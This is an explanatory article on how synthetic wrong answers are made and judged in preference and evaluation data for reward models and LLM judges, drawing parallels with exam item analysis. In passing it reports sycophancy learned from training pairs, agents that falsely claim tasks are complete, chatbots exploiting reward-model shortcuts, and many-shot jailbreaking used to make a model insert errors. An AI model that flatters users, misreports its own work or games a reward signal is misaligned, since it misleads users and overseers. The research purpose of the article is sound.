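# Judging the Quality of Machine-Generated Wrong Answers in Preference and Evaluation Data

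## Wrong answers in tests and in preference data

The wrong answers in a multiple-choice question determine much of what it measures. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on wrong answers. They pair a better and a worse response to the same request, then use the pair to train a model to prefer the better one or to test whether it already does. A language model now often writes the worse response. That response is much less useful if it carries a trace of how it was produced, because a model can then learn to recognise it by the trace instead of by its quality.

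### One question, used twice

*Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science* (Sadler, 1998) reports results from an astronomy test given to students in grades 8 to 12. One question was why summer is hotter than winter, and the students' choices were as follows.

| Option | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Earth's distance from the Sun changes | 45% |
| The Sun stands higher in the sky | 12% |
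| The northern hemisphere's distance from the Sun changes | 36% |
| Ocean currents bring warm water north | 3% |
| Greenhouse gases increase | 3% |

The second option is the *key*, the option or response that the data marks as correct or better. When the Sun is higher, its light falls on a smaller area of ground and heats it more. The other four options are *distractors*. The most popular distractor is wrong because northern summer arrives when Earth is farthest from the Sun. *Seasons are caused by Earth's distance from the sun*, from The Christian Science Monitor, uses this fact to rebut the misconception in its title.

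Students guessing at random would have chosen the correct answer 20 percent of the time. Sadler's students did worse, apparently because two of the distractors matched what many of them already believed. The test's developers had taken the distractors from published research on children's ideas and from their own interviews and open-ended tests. If the two distance options were replaced with "the Moon gives off heat in July" and "people light more fires", many more students would choose the correct answer, even though the question and the correct answer would be the same.

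The same question can also become a *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The prompt asks why summer is hotter than winter. The chosen response explains that the Sun climbs higher in summer and its light is more concentrated. The rejected response is just as fluent but wrongly attributes the heat to Earth being closer to the Sun. A model has to get the physics right to rank these two reliably, but it could rank the pair correctly without using any physics if the rejected response were gibberish. A *synthetic negative* is a rejected response or distractor that a model generated to be the worse answer.

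### How a model learns from a pair

Developers most often use preference pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small added layer that converts its final internal state into the score. To train another model, developers have it generate responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely.

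The link between scores and pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the response about the Sun's height a score of 2.0 and the response about Earth's distance 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model's estimated probability that the first response is better is 82 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18 percent and the loss 1.70. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result as 2.0 and 0.5.

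The formula has no term for why one response is better. Any text feature that helps push the two scores apart in the right direction lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to quality.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the chatbot on the same pairs without a separate reward model, so a flaw in the rejected responses affects the chatbot directly. It scores each response as β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant that the developer sets. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely, the difference in scores is 0.1 × (ln 20 − ln 0.5), or about 0.37. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a 59 percent probability that the chosen response is preferred.

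A third use involves no training. A developer can give a general-purpose language model the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and ask it which response is better. Researchers call this *LLM-as-a-judge*. Lambert reprints an early set of these instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. They tell the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway a verdict without making an answer better.

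### A perfect score that has nothing to do with quality

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs in which a model wrote the rejected responses and began every one with "That's a great question!", while no chosen response begins this way. The developer trains a reward model on 9,000 pairs and holds out 1,000 for testing. The reward model learns to subtract five points from any response that opens with the phrase and to give all other responses the same score.

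This model ranks all 1,000 held-out pairs correctly, each with a probability of σ(5), which is above 0.99. Holding pairs back doesn't reveal that the model relies on the phrase, because the same process wrote the training and held-out pairs. Deleting the phrase from the held-out pairs makes every pair a tie, so the model can do no better than a coin toss. Moving it to the front of the chosen responses instead reduces accuracy to zero, although neither change affects which answers are correct.

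The phrase is an *artifact*, a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses only because of how the developer made the data. The model learned a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label from the artifact instead of from quality. It lacks *quality discrimination*, the ability to tell better responses from worse ones by what makes them better. The central question about any set of synthetic negatives is whether a model learns a shortcut or quality discrimination from it. The accuracy in this example is not enough to tell, because a reward model with perfect judgement would also have scored 100 percent.

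*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates the causal attributes of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with the label in a particular dataset. It assumes that the causal relation would hold even if a different model wrote the answers or a different person labelled them. The stock phrase fails that test, since another generator would probably open its wrong answers differently. Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone, as with the moved phrase, is also a practical method. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies it to real preference models, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases and checking whether the model now scores it higher.

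Real datasets are rarely this bad, but some have a similar structure. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so which model wrote a response predicts its label. The larger model presumably writes better answers most of the time, so a model trained on these pairs could learn about quality, the small model's style, or both. There is evidence that reward models pick up the writer's identity. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences over responses from 21 language models, and found that the identity of the responding model was the strongest predictor of how the reward models behaved. Nobody wrote wrong answers on purpose for PRISM, and people simply liked some models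 more than others, so the problem can arise without a careless generator.

### What carries over from exams

Test developers have studied wrong answers for far longer than machine-learning researchers have, and much of their vocabulary has a direct counterpart.

| Exam | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Item | Preference pair, or a prompt with several responses |
| Test-taker | Reward model, judge or model in training |
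| Key | Chosen response |
| Distractor | Rejected response |

Researchers already use this correspondence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) treats 114 models as test-takers and 20,986 benchmark items, including preference pairs, as the exam, and fits a statistical model that psychologists developed for human tests. Some preference benchmarks also look like exams. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model one chosen and three rejected responses for most prompts, and describes the additional rejected ones as "distractions". Guessing then scores 25 percent instead of the 50 percent expected with a simple pair, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating weak models from strong ones. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), language-model judges pick the best of the same four responses, presented in shuffled order.

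Distractors and rejected responses also have a similar purpose, and either is useless if it attracts nobody. According to Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott (2014), in *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility*, an effective distractor attracts students of lower ability and students with misconceptions. By analogy, a good rejected response is one that a model with poor judgement would score too highly.

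### Where the comparison fails

An exam should ideally measure what people know without changing it, but its wrong answers can alter what they remember. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, had 128 undergraduates read two passages and then judge true/false statements about them. One false statement said that Joan of Arc took a vow of silence, when the passage said it was a vow of chastity. On a later recall test, students gave the false detail for 19 percent of the items they had seen as false statements, compared with 3 percent of the items that had not appeared in the true/false task. Feedback that restated the correct fact greatly reduced the problem. Learning wrong answers is thus a side effect of exams that teachers can limit, whereas the only purpose of a training pair is to change the model.

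Cues that give away the right answer do far more harm in training data than in exams. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, the average score was 0.66 on items whose longest option was the key and 0.62 on items without that flaw. It was 0.51 on items with implausible distractors and 0.47 on items without them. Even if the flaws account for all of both gaps, each raised the average score by only about four percentage points. A student meets such cues occasionally during one exam, whereas training repeats them across thousands of pairs and adjusts the model each time to lower the loss.

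Test developers also have more control over the text than people who build preference data. Sadler's answer options are a few words long, and the developers tried to match them in length and complexity. A chatbot's response may run to several paragraphs, with headings, a tone, and a typical opening and closing, and any of these can differ systematically between chosen and rejected responses.

Exams and reward models are also used on different populations. An exam is meant for a known group of people, and its designers can try out the items on a sample of that group. They need to do this because an item's difficulty depends on who takes it. Every astronomy professor and graduate student who took Sadler's test, for example, answered the question about summer correctly. A reward model stays fixed after training, but the responses it scores keep changing. Each round of reinforcement learning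 produces a slightly different chatbot, which did not exist when the reward model was trained, and pushes it toward responses the reward model scores highly. A shortcut that did no harm on the original pairs can fail on these new responses, or the chatbot can come to exploit it.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best in reinforcement learning when it shares its lineage with the chatbot it trains, and that results can degrade significantly when it doesn't. The reward model with the highest benchmark score is therefore not always the best choice. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that memorised shortcuts can inflate evaluation scores. They recommend test data that is very different from the training data, such as pairs of responses from models that the training set left out.

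### Two meanings of "discrimination"

The word "discrimination" is especially likely to mislead because it has two meanings here. In testing, *item discrimination* is a statistic for how well an item separates stronger from weaker respondents, where "stronger" means stronger on that particular set of items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies this sense to language models, so an item with high discrimination distinguishes more sharply between models with high and low overall performance. Quality discrimination is a property of a reward model, not of an item, and describes how the model tells responses apart.

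Item discrimination and quality discrimination can differ widely, as the stock-phrase data shows. Suppose ten reward models judge the 1,000 held-out pairs. Five of them learned the phrase and get every pair right. The other five, trained on different data, base their judgments on content and get 60 percent right. The first five have the highest total scores, so they count as the strong respondents. Many of the pairs separate them from the rest, so item discrimination across the set is high, even though these five models have no quality discrimination.

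The opposite case is common in real benchmarks. Before fitting their statistical model, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8 percent of the total, because every generative model had given the same answer. Such items can't discriminate among those models. On most of the removed items, though, the shared answer was correct.

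## How models are made to produce wrong answers

The artifacts in a rejected response depend largely on how the developer obtained it. Six methods are common. In three of them, the developer has a model produce a wrong answer on purpose, by writing a bad answer on request, answering a slightly different question, or adding an error to a good answer. In the other three, the developer collects ordinary mistakes from a weaker model, from one model's many answers to the same prompt, or from real use.

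The following problem shows how the results differ: "A jacket costs 80 dollars. The shop takes 25 percent off, then adds 10 percent sales tax. What does the buyer pay?" The discount lowers the price to 60 dollars and the tax adds 6, so the answer is 66 dollars. Assume that the chosen response explains this in a few clear sentences. The wrong answers below are invented for illustration.

### Asking for a bad answer

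The simplest approach is to tell a model to write a poor response. For the jacket, it might return "Who cares? Probably about 500 dollars." The developer wanted a difference in correctness, but this response is also rude and omits the calculation, so a reward model could reject it for its tone alone. The model may also write something curt that still gives the correct 66 dollars, which makes the pair's label doubtful.

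More specific requests give the developer some control. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) describes preference pairs for mental health support in which GPT-4.1 wrote the rejected replies. To vary the content and style of these replies, the researchers listed 11 harmful support strategies, including emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. They had first tried summarising downvoted Reddit comments, but the votes often reflected engagement instead of relevance. The preferred replies were summaries of real peer support from Reddit, so the preferred and rejected replies still differ in how they were produced as well as in how supportive they are.

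*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the model a first response and asks for a second that is worse on named aspects, such as a summary's coverage and accuracy. It can also ask for a better one. If a dataset contains both kinds, the second response is not always the rejected one, so traces of the rewriting are less useful as a shortcut for identifying the rejected response.

Their analysis describes a trade-off between wrong labels and unnatural responses. Each training pair has a weight β, which is its probability under the generation method divided by its probability in clean data. In clean data, models answer normally and people label the answers correctly. If β were 1 for every pair, training on the generated data would be equivalent to training on clean data.

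Suppose first that a model answers normally and a machine judge supplies the labels, reversing 10 percent of them. For a label that has only a 2 percent chance of being right, β is 0.9 + (0.98 × 0.1) / 0.02 = 5.8. Training therefore gives this probably wrong label almost six times the weight it should have. For a second response written to order, the label terms cancel and leave

β = P(second response | prompt, first response, label, instructions) / P(second response | prompt)

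If the instructions make "Who cares?" a thousand times more likely than usual, its weight is a thousand times too high. Asking for a bad answer is worthwhile when this distortion does less harm than the judge's errors would. The calculation optimistically assumes that the model always follows the request. Shen and colleagues suggest optionally having a judge check the answer afterwards.

### Answering a slightly different question

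A developer can get a wrong answer without asking for bad writing by having a model change the question slightly and then answer the new question as well as it can. If the new question is "How much does the shop take off an 80-dollar jacket in a 25 percent sale?", the answer is 20 dollars, and a clear explanation of that figure is a wrong answer to the original problem. Its tone and fluency should be close to those of the chosen response, but its topic is slightly different. The original problem involves tax and the rejected response never mentions it, so a reward model could learn to favour whichever response shares more words with the prompt.

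In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method at Meta to train a language-model judge without human preference labels.

1. They took 20,582 prompts that a model had classed as reasoning tasks from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. The model Mixtral 8x22B answered each prompt normally. This became the chosen response.
3. The same model then saw the prompt and its answer, wrote a modified prompt that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and answered that. The second answer became the rejected response.
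4. A judge model wrote 15 judgments of each pair. The researchers kept one that agreed with the label, or dropped the pair if none did.
5. They trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on the judgments they had kept, used the improved model as the judge, and repeated the process.

On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of preference pairs, the judge's score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 percent after one round of training and to 88.3 after five. The same starting model reached 87.0 when the researchers trained it in rounds on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Much of the gain came in the Chat Hard category, where the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. That category includes pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark whose builders also rewrote prompts to obtain off-target answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training and test pairs being built in similar ways.

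The researchers also tried the more obvious method of directly requesting a bad response to each of the same reasoning prompts, and otherwise trained the judge as before. That judge scored 80.7, clearly better than with no training but about three points below the 83.8 for altered instructions (the paper's table gives 83.5). Reshuffling the order of the responses in the benchmark changed the final judge's score by only 0.6 points, so order probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the paper reports only one score for each method and doesn't examine which features of the directly requested answers made them less useful.

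The altered question may still have the same answer as the original. If the new jacket problem adds the tax before the discount, the price is still 66 dollars, and the "rejected" response is correct. The paper's sample training pair has this fault. The task is to find the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. One response calls the result a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase", but both get 35 percent. In the training data, the judgment includes full marks for accuracy for both responses and a preference for one based on its terminology. Step 4 is a weak filter for such pairs because one agreeing judgment is enough to keep a pair. With 15 judgments made at random, 99.997 percent of them would pass.

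Later work has kept the method but changed how judges are trained on the resulting pairs. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used it to make training pairs for a judge called EvalPlanner. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the EvalPlanner data, which consists of 17,000 WildChat pairs with altered instructions and 5,000 maths pairs with wrong answers from a model's attempts to solve the problem, but replaced EvalPlanner's DPO with reinforcement learning. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0 percent on JudgeBench and EvalPlanner scored 56.6 percent, although both were trained on the same pairs. Their scores on RewardBench were almost equal.

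A response that answers a different question is not bad in itself, but a model trained only to reject it may learn to avoid it everywhere. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure by starting from a model's actual failure, such as a good answer in Chinese that uses three bullet points when the user asked for two. Another model writes a second prompt that this answer does satisfy, and the same two responses form a new pair with the labels swapped. In the jacket example, the explanation of the 20-dollar discount would be rejected for the original problem and chosen for the altered one. Because the labels are swapped, a model that ignores the prompt gets exactly one of the two pairs right.

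Adding 282 of these reversed pairs to 1,443 ordinary ones raised ranking accuracy on held-out second prompts from 6.8 to 62.3 percent. The test prompts came from the same kind of pipeline, so the size of the gain is hard to generalise, but a check with prompts from a different model showed a similar shift. The method excludes factual and mathematical errors because no truthful prompt would make them correct.

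### Taking answers from a weaker model

A developer with a strong and a weak model can get wrong answers without special instructions. Both models answer the prompt normally, and the weak model's answer becomes the rejected response. A small model might leave out the tax and answer 60 dollars. The two answers are meant to differ in competence, but they also reflect any other differences between the models, including length, vocabulary, formatting and tone.

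The Qwen3 pairs behind Olmo 3 are of this type. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers used 125,000 of them. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of a pool of 23 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the chosen responses were often much longer than the rejected ones. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response had at least 564 more tokens (words or parts of words). For the GPT-judged pairs, the figure was 538, so using a judge did not remove the imbalance. The developers then controlled for length, which made the trained model's answers considerably shorter but reduced its performance somewhat.

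Other differences within the pairs are harder to see than length. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user to please them, more than doubled after training on the preference data. Training on the strong/weak pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The developers did not intend to teach this behaviour, and reading a sample of the pairs would probably not have revealed it.

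A weak model can also be right, especially on a problem as easy as the jacket problem. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and labelled the larger model's response as better. A GPT-4o judge agreed with 80.5 percent of the labels. The judge also makes mistakes, so the 19.5 percent disagreement is not the labels' error rate. A larger difference in model size should make the labels more reliable. The choice of models may affect general ability less than it affects style. When *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) varied the models that supplied the pairs, average benchmark scores changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

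### Keeping the attempts that fail a check

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt both correctly and incorrectly. Out of 20 attempts at the jacket problem, 17 might reach the correct 66 dollars and three might reach 68 by subtracting the 10 percent tax from the 25 percent discount and taking 15 percent off. A program can sort the attempts by comparing their final figures with the known answer.

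In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 test pairs this way from difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair. The researchers considered using several models but decided against it because a weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, a judge could rely on differences in style, and judges tend to favour text from their own model, which is hard to measure when the responses come from different models. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.

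Automatic checkers failed some responses only because the correct answer was in an unexpected format. Keeping these responses would have left correct answers labeled as wrong and given judges a shortcut. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract and check each answer, and dropped every response on which the two checkers disagreed. Checking the final answer still reveals little about the reasoning, since a response can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

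Generating every pair with one model also ties the test to that model's weaknesses. When the researchers made a second set of pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude judged them with 44.8 percent accuracy, down from 64.3 percent on the GPT-4o pairs. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent on its own pairs and 53.9 percent on Claude's, so each model was the better judge of the other's pairs. Comparing judges on pairs from a single model will probably put that model at a disadvantage.

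### Putting an error into a good answer

A developer can have a model add a mistake to a correct solution instead of waiting for one to occur. In the solution to the jacket problem, the model might change "25 percent of 80 is 20" to "25 percent of 80 is 25" and carry the error through to a final price of 60.50 dollars. The method's main advantage is that almost everything else stays the same. If the model changes the first figure but not the others, the response contradicts itself, and a reward model could learn to detect contradictions instead of false statements.

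*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made wrong answers to its chat questions by inserting errors into correct ones. GPT-4o wrote the factual answers, and the researchers then got it to add errors through many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. In one wrong response, "entanglement" replaces "superposition" as the quantum concept that Schrödinger's cat illustrates. A reward model scored the right response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

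To separate content from style, the researchers had GPT-4o write every response in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "normal" comparisons match the styles, the "easy" ones give the chosen response the more elaborate style, and the "hard" ones give it to the rejected response. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on content should score well on all three types of comparison.

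Even with matched style, formatted chat responses averaged 489 tokens when they were wrong and 423 when they were right, a difference of 16 percent. In the maths section, where Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and checked the answers, both averages were 720. The inserted errors thus came with extra text that ordinary maths errors did not have, perhaps because a false claim takes more explaining. The imbalance is more obvious in the safety section, where GPT-4o wrote the chosen refusals to harmful requests and an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected harmful answers. The label can therefore be predicted from which model wrote the response.

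Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, use DeepSeek-V3.2 to write a counterpart to each labelled response. The counterpart should get the opposite verdict on one criterion, such as correctness, and otherwise stay the same. The counterpart to a failing response should therefore pass, so the synthetic response is not always the worse one. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match the intended label. This filter is stricter than the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, which required only one agreeing judgment. Adding the pairs to the training data raised a small judge's average score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the filter.

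### Collecting real failures

When a model fails on its own, its wrong answer does not have to be simulated. Suppose an agent, a model that operates a computer by itself, has to find the jacket's final price on the shop's website. It reads 60 dollars in the basket, where tax is not yet included, and reports that the task is complete. A judge of agents has to catch this type of mistake.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) collected such runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and colleagues who had not written them removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks. An automatic filter discarded runs in which a website blocked the agent, the network failed or the computer froze, since those failures would not reflect the agent's ability. Three people then labelled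 each remaining run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not found or verified it on the computer.

This produced 1,019 runs, 57 percent of which failed. Labelling them took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes per run. The researchers also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Many of the failed runs in this subset end with a claim of success. When 27 machine judges assessed the full benchmark, two-thirds of their errors were accepting an unfinished task.

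Failed runs were also markedly longer than successful ones. Agents that get lost probably do take more steps in real use, so this difference is not an artifact in the usual sense. But a judge that rejected runs for being long would still be using a shortcut, and it would fail on difficult tasks that need many steps.

Pairs built from real errors can also be badly unbalanced. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators rejected responses from several models, and an expert wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs. Preferring human writing to machine writing would be enough to rank 91 percent of the pairs correctly.

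### Combining the methods

Large benchmarks and training sets often use several methods, partly because not every subject has an automatic checker. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used 20 models and some human writers to answer 1,865 prompts. For factual questions, they combined ordinary responses with responses from a model told to make subtle errors, and kept a label only if two language models agreed on it. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". For maths, the team chose a provisional correct answer by majority vote, and people verified every item.

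Another 495 prompts test whether a response stays on topic, and models produced the rejected responses by answering altered instructions. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not check every item, so some pairs may contain two right answers. Because the pool of models is varied, the four responses to one prompt may also come from four different models. JudgeBench removes these differences by using a single model, whereas RewardBench 2 can only make them less predictable.

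For the safety training described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA obtained unsafe responses to harmful prompts either by using jailbreak templates or by prompting models normally and keeping the responses that a safety classifier flagged. For harmless prompts, it used templates that made models refuse needlessly. Five open models supplied both chosen and rejected responses, so knowing which model wrote a response should not be enough to reveal its label. The templates might still reveal the label if the refusals they produce have similar wording.

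The table compares the six methods on the jacket problem.

| Method | Example of a wrong answer | Intended difference | Likely unintended differences | How sure is it that the answer is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bad answer | "Who cares? Probably about 500 dollars." | Whatever fault the developer requests | Tone, effort, length, repeated phrases | Fairly sure if the fault is specific, but the model may not comply |
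| Alter the question | 20 dollars, the size of the discount | Fit to the prompt | Topic, overlap with the prompt's words | Unsure without a check, as both questions can have the same answer |
| Use a weaker model | 60 dollars, without tax | General competence | Length, vocabulary, formatting, habits such as agreeing with users | True on average, unsure for a single pair |
| Sample and check | 68 dollars, after taking 15 percent off | Correctness of the final answer | Few in style, but the errors are typical of one model | Very sure if the checker is reliable and handles formats well |
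| Insert an error | 60.50 dollars, from a wrong discount | One fact or step | Contradictions, extra text, traces of editing | Sure once someone confirms that the error is there |
| Collect real failures | 60 dollars, with a claim that the task is done | Success at a real task | Length, the author's style, faults in the environment | Very sure after careful human review, which is expensive |

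## Difficulty, discrimination and functioning distractors in exams

A definitely wrong answer is useless as a distractor if nobody would mistake it for the correct one. Test developers find such answers after an exam by counting which test takers chose each option. The statistics they use are simple and work for any group of respondents, including reward models.

### One item and 100 examinees

Suppose 100 people take an exam. Its developer ranks them by total score and splits them into a top half and a bottom half. They answer one of the items as follows.

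| Option | Top 50 | Bottom 50 | Share of all examinees | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 40 | 20 | 60% | +0.40 |
| A | 6 | 18 | 24% | −0.24 |
| B | 4 | 11 | 15% | −0.14 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1% | −0.02 |

The *difficulty index*, p, is the share of examinees who choose the correct answer, called the key. The name is misleading because a high p means an easy item, and some researchers call it "facility" instead. An option's *discrimination index* is the share of the top-scoring group that chooses it minus the share of the bottom-scoring group that does. It should be positive for the key and negative for every distractor. If 100 examinees take an item, and 40 of the top 50 and 20 of the bottom 50 choose the key, p is 0.60 and the key's discrimination index is 40/50 − 20/50 = 0.40. Many test developers compare only the top and bottom 27 percent of examinees, which sharpens the contrast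 but ignores everyone in between.

The four discrimination values sum to zero, as they always do when everyone answers, because the shares in each group add up to 1 and so the differences between the groups cancel out. The key's discrimination therefore comes entirely from the distractors: 0.24 from A, 0.14 from B and 0.02 from C. Deleting C would lower the key's discrimination only to 0.38 if the one person who chose C switched to the key. Deleting A would lower it to 0.16 if all 24 people who chose A switched to the key.

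An item's difficulty limits how well it can discriminate. If 95 of the 100 examinees chose the key, the discrimination index could not exceed 0.10, even if all five wrong answers came from the bottom half. Kehoe (1995), in *Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, warns that items discriminate much less well when more than 85 percent of examinees answer them correctly, or more than 85 percent incorrectly. For most items on a good test, Kehoe expects 30 to 80 percent of examinees to answer correctly.

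### Correlating a choice with the total score

Splitting examinees into two groups discards information, since the person in first place counts the same as the person in 50th. The *point-biserial correlation* uses every total score. It is the ordinary correlation between the total score and a variable that equals 1 for people who chose a given option and 0 for everyone else:

r = (M_option − M) / S × √(P / (1 − P))

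M_option is the average total score of the examinees who chose the option, and P is their share of all examinees. M and S are the average and standard deviation of all examinees' total scores. An item's own score is part of the total score, so researchers often subtract it from the total first and report a "corrected" correlation.

For the key, the point-biserial compares people who got the item right with people who got it wrong. For a distractor, it compares people who chose that distractor with everyone else, a group that includes both people who chose the key and people who chose another wrong answer. Attali and Fraenkel (2000), in *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items*, call this use for distractors "theoretically wrong" and warn that it can lead developers to reject good items.

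A distractor on a difficult item can correlate positively with exam scores. Suppose 20 of 100 examinees choose the key and average 80 points on the exam, 30 choose A and average 60, and 50 choose B and average 40. The overall average is 54. If the standard deviation is 20, the correlation between choosing A and exam score is 6/20 × √(0.3/0.7), or about +0.20. A developer who discards distractors with positive correlations would discard A, even though the people who chose it scored 20 points lower on average than those who chose the key.

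Attali and Fraenkel's version leaves out everyone who chose a different distractor:

r_DC = (M_D − M_DC) / S_DC × √(P_D / P_C)

M_D is the average score of the examinees who chose the distractor. M_DC and S_DC are the average and standard deviation of scores among examinees who chose either the distractor or the key. P_D is the share of all examinees who chose the distractor, and P_C is the share who chose the key. In the example, M_DC is 68. If scores are equally spread out within each of the three groups, S_DC is about 15.9 and A's correlation becomes −0.62.

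The choice of formula matters less on a typical exam. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018) applied both formulas to 635 distractors that 848 psychology students in Turin had seen. The correlation was negative for 88.3 percent of the distractors with the usual formula and 95.3 percent with the alternative.

Part of that increase is automatic, because the alternative removes other people who answered wrongly from the comparison group. They tend to have low scores, so the remaining group is stronger. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek (2020), in *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options*, found that the alternative gave a lower value for all but 5 of 1,820 distractors in an English test, by 0.16 on average. They therefore required a correlation below −0.15 instead of below zero. Forthmann,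 Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, point out that neither formula can show whether people who chose one wrong answer are more able than people who chose another, because neither compares one distractor directly with the others.

### The 5 percent rule and easy items

Discrimination statistics are not very informative about an option that hardly anyone chooses, so test developers also set a minimum share of examinees who must choose it. By the usual standard, a functioning distractor attracts at least 5 percent of examinees and appeals more to weaker examinees than to stronger ones. In the table above, A and B function and C doesn't. Many studies apply only the 5 percent criterion, so they count more distractors as functioning.

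The rule is hard to satisfy on an easy item. If 92 percent of examinees choose the key, only 8 percent are left for all the distractors, so no more than one can reach 5 percent. Raymond, Stevens and Deniz (2019), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, argue that this is especially unfair to professional licensing exams, where most candidates should get most items right. They proposed a threshold that depends on difficulty. Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, give it as

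minimum share = 0.1 − 0.1 × p

A distractor must attract at least a tenth of the wrong answers. The minimum is 1 percent of examinees when p is 0.90, 5 percent when p is 0.50, and 7 percent when p is 0.30, so the new rule is stricter than the old one on hard items. In the worked example the minimum is 4 percent, and distractor C still fails.

Replacing the 5 percent rule with the adjusted rule can reverse a conclusion about how many distractors function. Raymond and colleagues examined 840 five-option items from professional exams and found that most had one or two functioning distractors under the 5 percent rule, while 47.3 percent had three or four under the adjusted rule. The effect was smaller in Pan and Jiang's data, which covered 19 items and 44,332 medical students in China. Of the 76 distractors, 32 failed the 5 percent rule and 25 failed the adjusted rule.

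The adjusted rule describes how the wrong answers are spread across the distractors, and is a fair way to judge an author who had to write an easy item. But it doesn't show that each distractor contributes much to discrimination. When a developer compares the top and bottom halves of examinees, a distractor can add at most twice its own share of responses to the key's discrimination index. On an item with p = 0.95, a distractor that attracts 0.5 percent of examinees passes the adjusted rule but can add at most 0.01 to the index.

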